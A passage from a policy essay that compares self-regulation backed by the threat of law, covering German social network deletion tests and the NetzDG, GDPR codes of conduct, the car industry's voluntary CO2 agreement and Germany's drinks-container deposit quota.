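jugendschutz.net then tested them, in the summer of 2016 and again in early 2017, by reporting illegal posts as an ordinary user would. YouTube deleted the illegal content in 90% of cases, Facebook in 39% and Twitter in 1%, according to the federal government, the Bundesregierung (2020), in its evaluation of the law that followed. When jugendschutz.net reported the same posts again under its own name, the networks removed nearly all of them. Had it used its own name from the start, it would have concluded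 that they were keeping their promise.

The German parliament passed the Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz (NetzDG), or Network Enforcement Act, on 30 June 2017, only four or five months after the second test. The law required large networks to delete obviously illegal posts within 24 hours and, as a rule, other illegal posts within seven days. The FSM's *Making social networks safer with the NetzDG* puts the maximum fine for systematic violations at €50 million.

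This law also gave self-regulation a role. A network could refer difficult cases to a recognised self-regulator, whose decisions it then had to follow. At first nobody could use this option because no such body existed, as the Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group, noted in *Zahlen zur Anwendungspraxis des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes*. The FSM gained recognition only in January 2020, more than two years after the law took effect. Its panel of 50 lawyers was to decide cases within seven days, and Facebook and YouTube had signed up, according to Henrich (2020) in *Recognition granted to first self-regulatory body for illegal social network content analysis*.

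The panel made 230 decisions between 2020 and 2023. IRIS Merlin, a European legal news service, reported that YouTube alone received 250,957 complaints in the second half of 2018, or about 230 every four hours. Under the law, the panel was meant only for difficult cases, but it still made so few decisions that it can hardly have changed how the networks treated complaints in general.

It may still have been useful in the cases it did decide. In 2022 it found the content illegal in 35 of 98 cases. In the other 63, the network had an independent legal opinion in favour of leaving the post up. Without one, a cautious company might remove anything doubtful, because the law imposes heavy fines for failing to delete illegal content.

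The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, then displaced most of the NetzDG, and the FSM closed its panel at the end of June 2023. Networks can still ask the FSM for its opinion, but it no longer gives them the same legal certainty. Complaints about breaches of the EU act can go to a coordinator at the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal network regulator, which received more than 2,000 in 2025. Many concerned the reasons platforms gave for removing content or leaving it up. Firms deciding whether to join a scheme therefore have to allow for the possibility that legal protection based on national law will end when that law is displaced.

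### Effects, reviews and delays

It is hard to say whether the shield made firms do more than they would have done anyway. The 2007 summary does not compare members with similar firms outside the system, as King and Lenox did for chemical plants. The clearest improvement was in internet supervision, and it came from creating the KJM. The states wanted this unified supervision with or without the shield, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the shield.

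There is better evidence that legal protection persuades firms to take part. Under the federal law on films and games, the authority that lists harmful media cannot further restrict a product once a self-regulator has given it an age rating. The Hans Bredow Institute found that companies submitted a high proportion of their products, and that this protection helped make the system acceptable to them. Critics objected that it made mistaken ratings difficult to correct. The treaty's version of the protection covers broadcasting and the internet, but some companies with large online services were still reluctant to join a self-regulator.

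The 2007 evaluation did well at detecting problems. Outside researchers worked to a fixed date and told the governments that had commissioned them that part of their law had failed. The next evaluation looks weaker because the states will write the report themselves, with help from the KJM and other experts. It is also to examine what the new rules on operating systems and content warnings have achieved, not how the legal protection for firms that join works.

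The timing of the evaluation is also awkward. It is due three years after the amendment took effect, which means late 2028 if that happened in December 2025. The KJM had a year to decide which operating systems the rules cover. Companies then have another year to comply, or up to three years for systems already in production. Some products may therefore not have to comply until late 2029, a year after the evaluation.

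The networks' broken promises led to a law within months, whereas the treaty's faults took nine years or more to fix. Amending the treaty requires the approval of sixteen parliaments, while the NetzDG needed only one. The findings about the networks were also easier for politicians to use. That Twitter deleted 1% of illegal posts is easy to understand, but few voters will ever hear that a commission supervises self-regulators unsystematically. Youth protection was also less urgent because the binding rules were already in force and only the arrangements around them needed repair.

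The best available figures on the outcome are indirect. The FSM's public hotline received 25,536 reports in 2024, and the FSM found that 17,395 of them concerned real violations of German youth protection law. Almost half of these, 8,529, were about pornography that minors could open without an age check, although the treaty has required such checks since 2003. The hotline's total rose to 28,598 reports in 2025, according to heise online's *Youth Protection 2025*. The KJM's caseload also grew significantly over the two years before its April 2025 report, according to *Youth protection organisations report high numbers of checks and complaints* (Etteldorf, 2025).

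These figures do not prove that the shield failed. They depend on how many people complain and how actively the authorities search, and the amount of material online has grown enormously since 2003. They also include sites abroad and sites that never joined a self-regulator. The hotline's record on child sexual abuse material, which the shield does not cover, shows roughly how much location matters. In 2024, all such material it found on German servers was removed, after 1.5 days on average, while 7% of the material on servers abroad was still online after four weeks.

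## Codes approved under a law already in force: the GDPR

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has governed the use of personal data across the EU since May 2018. Its Articles 40 and 41 allow trade associations to draft codes of conduct that spell out what the regulation requires in their line of business. Public authorities keep all their powers over the firms that sign up to a code, whereas Germany's youth protection treaty limits what the supervisor can do to a firm that follows its self-regulator's decisions.

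Codes can be useful because the regulation is general. For instance, it requires "appropriate" security from both a village clinic and a company that stores data for hundreds of hospitals. A code can specify which measures the clinic needs. It can also cover how firms obtain parents' consent, report data breaches or settle disputes with customers.

### From draft to supervision

An association sends its draft code to a national data protection authority, which approves it if it complies with the regulation and contains sufficient safeguards. If the code covers several member states, the authority must first ask for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the heads of the national authorities. After a favourable opinion, the European Commission can also declare the code generally valid within the EU. Companies outside the EU can then commit to it by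 contract to show that they will protect data sent to them from Europe.

The code must also provide for a monitoring body, an accredited organisation that checks whether members follow it. This body has to convince the authority that it is independent, knows the industry and has no conflicts of interest. It also decides which firms are eligible, reviews how the code is working and handles complaints. If a member breaks the code, the body must take action, which can include suspending or excluding the member, and must tell the authority what it did and why. The authority must withdraw accreditation if the body stops meeting the conditions.

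Suppose a cloud company keeps a customer's files for a year after she has closed her account, and she complains to the monitoring body. The body can suspend the company from the code. The authority can fine the company, and fines for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The authority can impose a fine even if the monitoring body looked into the same complaint and found nothing wrong.

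### What membership is worth

A firm can use its membership of an approved code as evidence that it complies with the regulation. This matters most to firms that handle data on behalf of others, because their customers are allowed to hire only suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance. Global Compliance News made this point about Spain's first industry code, which covers clinical research and the monitoring of drug safety.

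Under Article 83, authorities must also take membership into account when they decide whether to fine a firm and how much. But membership is only one of eleven factors, and the article does not specify its weight. An authority might even count membership against a firm because it broke rules it had promised to follow. In its *Report on the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), Selbstregulierung Informationswirtschaft (SRIW), a German association that develops codes, asked the Commission to rule this out by clarifying that membership is a positive factor in itself.

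For most firms, a discount on fines is worth very little. According to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), authorities had imposed more than 6,680 fines, or a little over 1,000 a year, in an economy with millions of firms. Ireland and Luxembourg accounted for about €3.5 billion of the €4.2 billion total, so fines elsewhere averaged roughly €100,000. A firm with a one in 1,000 chance of such a fine each year, which is probably too high for most, would lose an average of €100 a year. If membership halved that loss, the firm would save €50, less than an auditor is likely to charge for an hour. A large cloud provider has far more at stake, in both fines and sales.

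The firms in Segerson and Miceli's model would spend a good deal on a voluntary commitment because it could avert a law. Joining a GDPR code can't do that, since the regulation binds members and non-members alike. A firm can gain only clearer rules, better evidence of compliance to show its customers and perhaps a smaller fine. But the public loses less when a code fails, because the authority can enforce the regulation straight away. Nobody has to agree on what should trigger a new law or wait for a parliament to pass it. The EU later combined a code with binding duties in a similar way for general-purpose AI.

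### How many codes there are

In July 2024, six years after the regulation took effect, the Commission counted two EU-wide codes, both for cloud services, and six national ones. The EDPB's *Codes of conduct*, the official register, now lists three EU-wide codes and about 25 national ones. (The register has 41 entries, but some are national rules for accrediting monitoring bodies.) The new EU-wide code covers companies that provide services for clinical research. The national codes cover businesses as different as Polish hospitals, Austrian bookkeepers and temporary employment agencies in Luxembourg.

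The Commission's 2024 figure looks too low, so the number of codes has probably not quadrupled since then. Italy alone had approved four codes by March 2024, according to the EDPB, and Poland, the Netherlands and Portugal had at least one each. Some codes on the register also cover public bodies rather than an industry regulating itself. The codes for German notaries and Danish parish councils have no monitoring body, because the regulation does not require one for public bodies.

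Where a code has a monitoring body, that body may be an internal committee or a multinational firm. The consultancy KPMG monitors the Polish hospitals, while the clinical research federation uses an internal supervisory committee. The EDPB records that members of the cloud infrastructure code, known as CISPE, can choose among three monitors, including a subsidiary of the accounting firm EY. An internal committee is presumably cheaper than an outside auditor, but it has more reason to be lenient with the firms that set it up. Members who can choose their auditor may prefer the least demanding one.

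Finding and accrediting a monitoring body can delay a finished code. On 9 March 2023, the Italian data protection authority approved a code for telemarketing, an industry on which it had imposed large penalties. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Italian Data Protection Authority approves Code of Conduct on Telemarketing* (2023), the code could take effect only once its monitoring body had been accredited. The authority accredited that body on 7 March 2024 (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, *Codice di condotta in materia di telemarketing e teleselling*, 2024). The GDPR still applied to telemarketers during that year, so the public kept its legal protection while it waited for the extra monitoring.

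### The EU Cloud Code of Conduct

The Belgian authority was quicker with the EU Cloud Code of Conduct, though it still acted three years after the regulation took effect. On 20 May 2021, it approved the code and accredited the monitoring body, SCOPE Europe, a Brussels subsidiary of SRIW. The EDPB (2021) had just adopted its opinions on this code and on CISPE, the first two EU-wide codes to reach it.

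By the end of 2025, providers had declared that more than 1,750 services followed the code, according to SCOPE Europe's *Celebrating achievements and collaboration in 2025*. A provider can declare many services, so the number of companies is smaller. Providers include Salesforce, T-Systems and Sparkoo, a company in the Huawei Cloud business.

The provider first assesses itself, then applies. It must explain how its service complies with each of the code's controls, the specific requirements that SCOPE Europe checks (SCOPE Europe, *Verification of Declaration of Adherence*, 2025, on T-Systems). SCOPE Europe selects some controls to examine more closely. If the provider's information seems inconsistent or false, SCOPE Europe asks for independent reports to support it (SCOPE Europe, 2026, on Salesforce).

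The code has three levels of compliance. At the first, SCOPE Europe relies on information from the provider. At the second, independent certificates and audits support part of the provider's case, and at the third they support all of it. Salesforce, T-Systems and Sparkoo are at the second level, so outside auditors have confirmed some of their claims, while others depend on what the provider told SCOPE Europe and how well SCOPE Europe questioned it.

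This is much stricter than the original Responsible Care programme, but it relies heavily on documents. The German testers had to pose as ordinary users to catch Twitter leaving illegal posts up. A monitor that had only read Twitter's procedures might well have found them satisfactory.

Complaints are another way to catch a breach, and SCOPE Europe has an independent process for handling them. It also says providers that break the code face substantial penalties. Its verification reports are a poor guide to how often this happens, because each covers a single provider's application. Judging the enforcement would require the total number of complaints SCOPE Europe received, the number it upheld, and the number of services it suspended or excluded.

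There is also some reason to question SCOPE Europe's independence. It runs the code's secretariat and is listed in the register as both the code's owner and its monitor. Its parent, SRIW, campaigns for wider use of codes. The Belgian authority was satisfied that there was no conflict of interest, and it can revoke the accreditation if that changes. Even so, an organisation that promotes a code has little reason to publicise failures by the code's members.

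It is harder to tell whether the code makes providers more careful with data. Some of the certificates members submit probably date from before they joined, in which case the measures were already in place. A study like King and Lenox's would need comparable figures on data breaches or violations for members and non-members.

### Why there are not more codes

Businesses told the Commission that codes had great potential as a cheap way to comply, tailored to each industry. Stakeholders mainly blamed the low uptake on burdensome requirements (including the need for a monitoring body), a lack of engagement from the authorities, and slow approval. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2019) had warned five years earlier that extra procedural steps for cross-border codes would hinder their approval.

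SRIW's account is more specific. National authorities have disagreed about which of them is competent to approve a code, and this has delayed some approvals and suspended others. The EDPB normally has eight weeks to give an opinion, with an optional extension, so its deadline is not the main problem. Accreditation rules differ by country, so a body that monitors codes in two countries must meet two sets of requirements. Competitors who draft detailed rules together may also attract attention from antitrust authorities.

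Monitoring bodies also face a financial risk. They must publish a list of the services that follow the code, and it is unclear whether they are liable if a customer relies on the list and suffers a loss. SRIW wants a limit on this liability, like the one some laws give auditors. A limit would make a monitoring body cheaper to run but would weaken one incentive to check members carefully.

The digital industry association Bitkom worked on a code for pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other identifying details with artificial labels. The law professor Gerald Spindler wrote in SRIW's *GDPR's 5th Anniversary Resumée* (2023) that the project stalled because the authorities took different positions. Spindler chaired SRIW's advisory board, so he was hardly neutral, but the project is still an example of an industry that wanted a code and could not get one.

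Some of SRIW's proposed remedies go further than the problem requires. It wants authorities to approve a code unless they find a conflict with the regulation, whereas they now have to find that it provides sufficient safeguards. It also wants associations to be free to choose which authority approves an EU-wide code. They would have every reason to choose a lenient one. SRIW replies that the EDPB's opinion is enough to keep standards uniform, but it also stresses that this opinion does not bind the approving authority. (If the authority ignores it, other authorities can ask the EDPB for a binding decision.)

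The Commission's 2024 recommendations were milder. It called for a more transparent process with clear timelines, and for the authorities and the EDPB to work more actively with the associations that draft codes. In its strategy for 2024 to 2027, the EDPB had already promised to support codes and explain to stakeholders how to use them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Does the GDPR Need Fixing?* pointed out that the Commission did not call for changes to the regulation itself.

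In May 2025, the Commission proposed a small amendment to Article 40. It would require those who encourage codes to consider the needs of companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized, as they already must for smaller ones. The amendment would not speed up approval or give members a larger reward.

Better engagement also takes staff, which the authorities are short of. Together they receive more than 100,000 complaints a year, and they regard a lack of resources and expertise as the main limit on enforcement. SRIW argues that monitoring bodies could relieve them by watching whole industries on their behalf. That may be true once a code is running, but the authority first has to examine the draft, negotiate with the association and accredit the monitor, which takes time away from complaints.

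SRIW says industry is willing to write more codes but is held back by complex procedures and overly strict expectations. A more sceptical reading is that companies gain too little from joining a code. The GDPR offers them far less legal protection than German film and games companies get from an age rating. If it offered as much, associations might put up with slow approval.

The number of firms that join a code after its approval should help distinguish these explanations. Approved codes should have many members if procedure is the main obstacle, and few if the reward is too small. The EU Cloud Code covers 1,750 services, which supports SRIW's explanation. But cloud providers sell to businesses that have to check their suppliers, so they gain more from joining than most firms would. Associations that expected few members may also never have drafted a code. Membership figures from industries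 that sell mainly to consumers would be a better test.

Both explanations are probably right to some extent, since an association has to weigh the reward against the trouble of getting a code approved. Of the two remedies, faster approval should do little harm as long as the authorities still read the drafts carefully. A guaranteed discount on fines would weaken the regulation for every member, including those that break the code without being caught, so it would be safe only if monitoring bodies were good at finding breaches.

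## Numerical targets with a law in reserve: carbon dioxide from European cars

In 1998 ACEA, an association of European car makers whose members included Volkswagen, Renault, Fiat and Ford, promised to cut the carbon dioxide (CO2) from its members' cars. No EU law limited these emissions at the time, whereas the GDPR already bound firms when they signed up to a code. The European Commission held a law in reserve in case the car makers failed.

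The average new car sold in the EU in 1995 emitted 186 grams of CO2 per kilometre in the official laboratory test. ACEA promised that its members' new cars would average 140 grams by 2008, a cut of about a quarter. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) set out the other terms. ACEA was to reach 165 to 170 grams by 2003 and examine that year whether it could go on to 120 grams by 2012. The Commission and ACEA would monitor progress together, and they published annual reports. The target applied to ACEA's members collectively, with no penalty for missing it.

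Instead, the Commission said it intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress towards it. It would judge progress "in particular" against the 2003 range. It would also consider whether factors outside ACEA's control had caused any shortfall, so a shortfall would not automatically lead to a proposal.

### How the threat doubled the offer

*Beyond Voluntary* (Milor, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from the archives of the French car maker PSA, which held many of ACEA's internal papers. In 1997 ACEA offered 155 grams by 2005, measured with an outgoing version of the test. Under the new version, the offer came to 169 grams. The Commission rejected it as "business as usual".

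At a workshop in Strasbourg in February 1998, the Commission presented ideas for a law that included sales bans and financial penalties for the models that used the most fuel. It also told the car makers that it would accept nothing weaker than 140 grams. Three weeks later, ACEA offered 140. The threat roughly doubled the annual cut in emissions that the industry was willing to promise, from about 1.7 grams in its first offer to about 3.5 in its second, much as Segerson and Miceli's model would predict.

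The car makers were most afraid of the European Parliament, which had talked of a limit of 90 grams and would have had a say in any law. Environment ministers wanted 120, but the Commission's industry department had been ready from the start to give up that figure, and a voluntary agreement let it keep Parliament out. So the threat of a law produced a much stronger promise than the industry first offered, but a weaker one than the politicians had asked for. A law might not have delivered 120 grams either, since the member states had already rejected two Commission proposals for CO2-related taxes.

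The collective target was a German demand. Porsche's cars averaged 264 grams in 1997 and BMW's 200, and the German makers feared that individual targets would mark them out as "black sheep" and expose them to sanctions. The makers of smaller cars refused to go below 140 to compensate for them. The companies never agreed who would cut how much, and ACEA gave the Commission only combined figures. Any company could therefore free ride on the others, and nobody could say that it had broken its promise.

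The Commission then turned to the Japanese and Korean associations. They wanted to promise a 25% cut, which would have left them at about 147 grams because their cars emitted more to begin with. The Commission told them to accept 140 grams or face a law. They agreed, with a deadline of 2009. Their milestones were also slightly easier, according to DieselNet's *EU*, a technical summary of the three agreements. The Japanese makers had a range of 165 to 175 grams for 2003, and the Koreans had until 2004 to reach 165 to 170.

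### An easy milestone

ACEA's members started from 185 grams, slightly below the average for all new cars. They had thirteen years to cut 45 grams, or about 3.5 a year. By 2003 they had cut almost 12%, to 163 grams, according to the European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (2005). This comfortably beat the milestone, but it was a cut of only 22 grams in eight years, or about 2.8 a year. To cut the remaining 23 grams in the five years left, they needed to average 4.6 a year.

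Steady cuts from 185 grams to 140 would have put ACEA at 157 grams in 2003, but the milestone for that year allowed 170. ACEA could have met it by cutting less than 2 grams a year, and would then have had to cut 6 grams a year to reach the target.

The milestone also counted cuts made before the promise. ACEA's average had fallen to 178 grams by 1998, a drop of 2.3 grams a year. If its members had kept up that pace, they would have reached about 166 grams in 2003 and met the milestone without doing anything new.

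The agreement allowed for slow progress at first and faster progress later, because new engines take years to develop and spread through a range of models, and some needed cleaner fuels that were not yet on sale. Instead, ACEA cut 9 grams between 1998 and 2000, which brought it into the 2003 range three years early, and then slowed down.

A reviewer who expects most of the progress to come late needs evidence that it is coming, such as the engines each company is developing. But the European Commission's *Monitoring of ACEA's Commitment on CO2 Emission Reductions from Passenger Cars* (2005), a joint report with ACEA, said that competitive reasons prevented it from reviewing individual companies' research programmes. IEMA reported that Amanda Sauer of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, complained that nobody knew how the companies planned to reach the target.

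### What the 2003 review found

The review based on the 2003 figures came out in June 2005. The Commission had carried it out jointly with ACEA and the Japanese association, with help from the German Aerospace Centre. They concluded that both associations had met all their obligations so far, and that nearly all of the reduction came from better technology. Fuel-economy labels and taxes, which governments were supposed to use to support the strategy, had made a negligible difference.

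The same documents contained clear signs of trouble. The Commission pointed out that the gaps the industry had to close each year were growing. ACEA still promised its best efforts but declined to repeat a concluding statement it had confirmed in earlier reports. Yet the joint report described ACEA as "fully in line" with its 2008 commitment.

Officials seem to have known that the car makers would miss their target. In 2005 an unnamed EU source told Just Auto that European car makers would end up at 145 to 148 grams, and that this was common knowledge within the Commission but "politically incorrect" to say. Emissions turned out to be higher than the source had forecast.

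The Commission therefore detected the problem in its review but did not judge it a failure, partly because it had said it would measure progress mainly against the 2003 milestone range, which ACEA had beaten. If the milestone had been 157 grams, ACEA would have missed it by 6 grams, with five years to go. The Commission could still have acted on the slowdown. In 1999, ministers had asked it to propose measures immediately, including laws, if it became clear that any of the associations would not keep its promise.

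### Why the car makers missed the target

ACEA's average fell only from 162.5 grams in 2003 to 159.7 in 2006. In February 2007 the European Commission's *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007) concluded that the voluntary agreement "did not succeed" and that legislation was necessary. The Commission deserves some credit for saying so before the deadline.

In 2008 ACEA's members averaged 152.3 grams, having made about 33 grams of the 45-gram cut they promised. The Japanese makers reached 142.6 grams in 2009 and the Koreans 141.8, according to the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010). The three associations were within about 2 grams of each other in 2008. The Japanese and Koreans look far more successful mainly because their deadline fell a year later, when a recession pushed buyers towards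 smaller cars.

The industry had given its explanation in advance. After reaching the 2003 range early, ACEA warned that further progress would be far harder and could be costly, Just Auto reported. In the joint report on 2003, it called the target extremely ambitious, technically and economically. Its members' cars had become 12% heavier since 1995, and it had warned during the negotiations that new rules on safety, noise and pollution would add weight. By this account, carmakers improved their engines, but much of the gain went into moving heavier cars. Governments had also made little use of taxes to steer buyers towards efficient models.

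Some of this is true. The Commission itself described the governments' use of taxes as disappointing. But ACEA had stated in its promise that it needed no additional tax measures to reach its target. In the 2005 review, it also agreed that the assumptions behind the promise had held and that nothing had prevented its members from keeping the promise. Safety rules can explain some of the extra weight, but they did not require more powerful engines.

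Transport & Environment, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, had predicted from the start that the agreement would fail. Its director, Jos Dings, said in 2005 that ACEA would miss its 2008 target. He suspected that the industry wanted to present that target as already too tough to get an easier one afterwards.

The group's best evidence came from comparing companies, which ACEA's combined figures did not allow. In October 2006, Curtis reported in *For once, some good news about car makers and CO2* that Fiat, PSA, Renault and Ford were on track for 2008, while three-quarters of the big brands were not. Volkswagen had made less than half as much progress as Renault. These companies faced the same regulations and sold to many of the same customers, so it is hard to blame the missed target on conditions that affected them all. If each company had made its own promise, the public would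 have known which ones were breaking it.

### The law that followed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) became law in April 2009, almost four years after the review and two years after the Commission's finding. It set a limit of 130 grams per kilometre for the average new car and a target of 95 grams from 2020. The 130-gram limit covered 65% of each maker's cars in 2012 and all of them only from 2015, seven years after ACEA's deadline.

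The regulation fixed the main weaknesses of the agreement. Each manufacturer has its own target, which is looser if its cars are heavier, and the Commission publishes every manufacturer's results each year. Companies can still form a pool and meet a target together, but they must name a member who will pay if they miss it. Small manufacturers can apply for looser targets.

A company that exceeds its target pays a fine, which the regulation calls a premium. In 2016, a company that sold a million cars and exceeded its target by 5 grams would have owed €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each of the other two, or €235 million in total. Since 2019 every gram has cost €95, so the same excess would now cost €475 million.

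For most companies it was cheaper to comply. In *Evaluation of Regulations 443/2009 and 510/2011 on the reduction of CO2 emissions*, Kollamthodi (2015) presented a review by the consultancy Ricardo-AEA, which found that compliance cost about €10 per gram for each car between 2007 and 2013. Forecasts from 2007 had put the cost at €30 to €68. This casts doubt on ACEA's warnings about cost, although some of the emissions reductions may have been cheap because they appeared only in laboratory tests.

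### Before and after the law

To get from the 2008 average of 153.6 grams to 130 in 2015, the industry had to cut 3.4 grams a year, almost the same pace ACEA had promised in 1998, which makes the two periods easier to compare. The International Council on Clean Transportation's *CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2016) gives an average of 119.6 grams for 2015, well under the limit. The official averages for all new cars, with the Commission's figures for earlier years, are as follows.

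| Period | Average at start and end (g/km) | Fall per year (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1998, before the agreement | 186 to 180 | 2.0 |
| 1998–2006, under the agreement | 180 to 161.3 | 2.3 |
| 2006–2009, law announced and adopted | 161.3 to 145.7 | 5.2 |
| 2009–2015, law phased in | 145.7 to 119.6 | 4.4 |

(The earlier figures cover fewer countries than the later ones, and the test changed slightly, but these differences are too small to affect the pattern.)

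Emissions fell only slightly faster under the agreement than before it. ACEA's own figures also suggest this, since at their pace before the promise its members would have reached about 155 grams in 2008, less than 3 grams above the actual result. But that pace is based on only three years, which is a short period for projecting a trend, and it may already include some effect of the promises that German car makers made to their government in 1995 and French ones to theirs in 1996.

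The Ricardo-AEA evaluation was more favorable to the agreement. It attributed more than 65% of the reduction in emissions from cars to the regulation, 22% to the voluntary agreement, and 11% to improvements that would have happened anyway. These shares depend heavily on how fast cars would have improved without any policy. The evaluation also noted that fuel prices and national policies may have affected emissions, but it did not separate out their effects.

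The pace more than doubled after 2006, before any manufacturer had a binding limit to meet. Companies may have been preparing for the law, since new models take years to develop. But Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) attributed the new fuel-saving models of 2008 to record oil prices and new car taxes based on CO2, as well as to the coming law. In 2009 the recession and government payments to people who scrapped old cars also helped.

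The recession cannot explain why the fall continued until 2015. The limit does not fully explain it either, because the average dropped below 130 grams two years early and kept falling. Manufacturers may have been working towards the 95-gram target, or responding to taxes and fuel prices that would have led them to cut emissions even without a limit.

Part of the earlier progress came from a switch to diesel cars, which emit less CO2 than comparable petrol cars. Diesels rose from about a quarter of ACEA's sales in 1995 to almost half in 2003. With the 1995 mix of petrol and diesel, ACEA's 2003 average would have been about 167 grams instead of 163, so the switch accounts for roughly 4 grams of the 22-gram reduction. This estimate is rough because people who switched to diesel may also have bought bigger cars. The Commission also worried about other pollutants from the extra diesels, particularly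 soot.

### Emissions on the road

All these figures come from a laboratory test, and cars emit more on the road. Gardner Web's *Emissions from Europe's Cars 38% Worse than Ratings Indicate* reports the International Council on Clean Transportation's estimate of that gap, made soon after the industry first beat the 130-gram limit. The council warned that the gap wiped out more than half of the official reduction.

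A growing gap between test and road emissions would distort the comparison much more than a constant one. If new cars emitted 10% more on the road than in the test in 1998 and 38% more in 2013, when the official average was 126.6 grams, road emissions would have fallen from 198 grams to about 175. That is a fall of 1.5 grams a year, compared with 3.6 in the official figures.

Transport & Environment (2018) estimated that road emissions from new cars had fallen by only about 10% in the twenty years since the voluntary agreement, and hardly at all in the last five. It said manufacturers had met their 2015 targets largely by exploiting flexibilities in the test. If this is right, most of the faster decline after 2006 appeared only in laboratory results. The law may have made the problem worse, because a fine of up to €95 per gram gives manufacturers a strong reason to seek reductions in the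 test, which count as much as reductions on the road.

The Ricardo-AEA evaluation also called the test a key weakness. It estimated lifetime fuel savings of €1,330 for the owner of a petrol car and €976 for the owner of a diesel, compared with a forecast of about €3,200. So the law did better than the voluntary commitment on the test that both used, but its advantage on the road was much smaller and may have been slight. The EU has used a newer test since 2021.

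### A binding target can also give way

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019) replaced the 2009 law and contains later targets. As it stood in July 2025, it required cuts, relative to the 2021 level, of 15% from 2025, 55% from 2030 and 100% from 2035. In June 2025, with the 15% target already in force, Parliament and the Council allowed manufacturers to meet it on average over the three years from 2025 to 2027 instead of each year.

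Suppose a company sells a million cars a year, has a target of 90 grams, and averages 98 grams in 2025, 92 in 2026 and 80 in 2027. Under the old rule it would owe €760 million for the first year and €190 million for the second. Under the new rule it owes nothing, because its three-year average is exactly 90. The new rule lets the company leave most of its cuts until the end, but doesn't let it emit more over the three years.

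ACEA's promise also allowed for slow progress at first and faster progress later. But a company that fails to catch up by 2027 now faces a fine for the whole period. The larger the expected fine, the harder the company will lobby to change the rules again before it is due.

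## How the trigger is written: bottles, phone chargers and disinformation

Under its agreement with ACEA, the European Commission decided for itself whether the car makers' progress was poor enough to justify a law. Germany had already tried to make a similar decision automatic rather than leave it to politicians. Under its Packaging Ordinance of 1991, a deposit on cans and throwaway bottles would become compulsory if refillable containers fell below 72% of the drinks market.

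### Germany's 72% rule

The ordinance required a deposit on all single-use drinks containers, but exempted firms that joined the Green Dot, a national scheme that collected used packaging from households. For beer, mineral water and several other drinks, the exemption lasted only as long as refillables kept their 72% share. No company signed a promise, but the drinks industry knew that its firms together had to maintain that share to avoid the deposit.

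The quota required only that refillables keep their existing market share. *Dosenpfand und Kreislaufwirtschaft* (Adamski, 2002) puts that share at 71.69% in 1991 and 73.55% in 1993. The German soft drinks association, wafg, describes the quota as a way of fixing the market share where it was.

The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Germany* (2004) describes the trigger as revised in 1998. If the share of refillables fell below 72% in a calendar year, the government had to publish the figure and survey the following twelve months. If the second figure was also too low, the exemption ended about six months after the government published it, but only for drinks whose own share of refillables had fallen below its 1991 level. The second survey protected firms from a single unusual year but slowed the procedure.

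### Five years from the shortfall to the deposit

The share of refillables first fell below the threshold in 1997, at 71.33%. The government published that figure in January 1999, and the follow-up survey, which ran until January 2000, confirmed the shortfall. Prompt publication of the follow-up results would have brought in the deposit by about the start of 2001. But they came out only in July 2002, according to the Bundesregierung's *Dritte Verordnung zur Änderung der Verpackungsverordnung* (2004), an amendment to the ordinance that includes the government's reasons. The deposit began on 1 January 2003 and covered beer, mineral water and fizzy soft drinks. By then a further survey had put the share of refillables at 63.81%.

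Politics caused some of the delay. The government of Social Democrats and Greens wanted to replace the quota with a simpler deposit on all environmentally inferior containers, but the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, blocked the change in 2001. It preferred a new industry pledge, under which bottlers would put at least 24.5 billion litres a year into environmentally sound packaging and pay a penalty of up to DM 500 million (about €256 million) if refillables fell below 21.5 billion litres two years running. Germans had bought about 22 billion litres in refillables in 1998, when the share was already too low, so the pledge would have allowed a further decline before anyone paid. The federation of consumer advice centres objected that self-commitment had not worked for drinks since 1991.

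Meanwhile, drinks makers and retailers asked a Berlin court to stop the environment ministry from publishing the follow-up results, which it planned to release in September 2001. The court refused in August 2001, and a higher court also refused in February 2002. In June the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear the case, mainly because the firms had known since January 1999 what might happen and had never brought a full lawsuit. A court in Düsseldorf found the deposit unlawful, but the federal courts let it go ahead. According to DW's *Industry Loses Fight Against Can Deposit* (2002), the last appeal failed five days before the deposit began.

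The figures came out ten months after the ministry's planned date. If the lawsuits caused that delay, they were probably worth the money even though they failed. Two federal ministries estimated that the deposit would cost business an extra €135 million a year, and the retailers' association put the running costs at €750 million a year. The delay therefore saved business between about €110 million and €625 million, far more than the lawyers are likely to have charged.

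The trigger was also less automatic than it looked, because it depended on a government decision to publish the survey. In December 2004 the European Court of Justice criticised this and ruled that Germany had broken EU law on the free movement of goods. Firms could not tell whether or when the deposit would come until the government published, so the Court thought it unreasonable to expect them to have a return system ready six months later. The short notice was hardest on foreign mineral water producers, who sold about 71% of their water in Germany in single-use plastic, while German producers used single-use packaging for only about 10% of theirs.

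German firms were not ready either. Andreas Troge, head of the Federal Environment Agency, complained that after nine months to prepare they still had no national return system. According to DW, they had been counting on winning in court. At first, customers could get their deposit back only where they had bought the drink. The industry promised a national system by October 2003 but suspended work that July, arguing that it lacked a proper legal framework for investing billions of euros (DW's *German Can Deposit Saga Incurs EU’s Wrath*).

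Retailers only had to accept containers of the type, shape and size they sold, so some then introduced bottles in their own shapes to take back fewer containers. The government closed this loophole from 2006, when a national return system also began.

### What the deposit did to refillables

The government introduced the deposit to protect refillables. *Bundesweite Erhebung von Daten zum Verbrauch von Getränken in Mehrweggetränkeverpackungen* (Cayé, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) covers two decades of data on the drinks first subject to the deposit. The table shows the percentage of these drinks sold in refillable containers.

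| Drink | 2004 | 2008 | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
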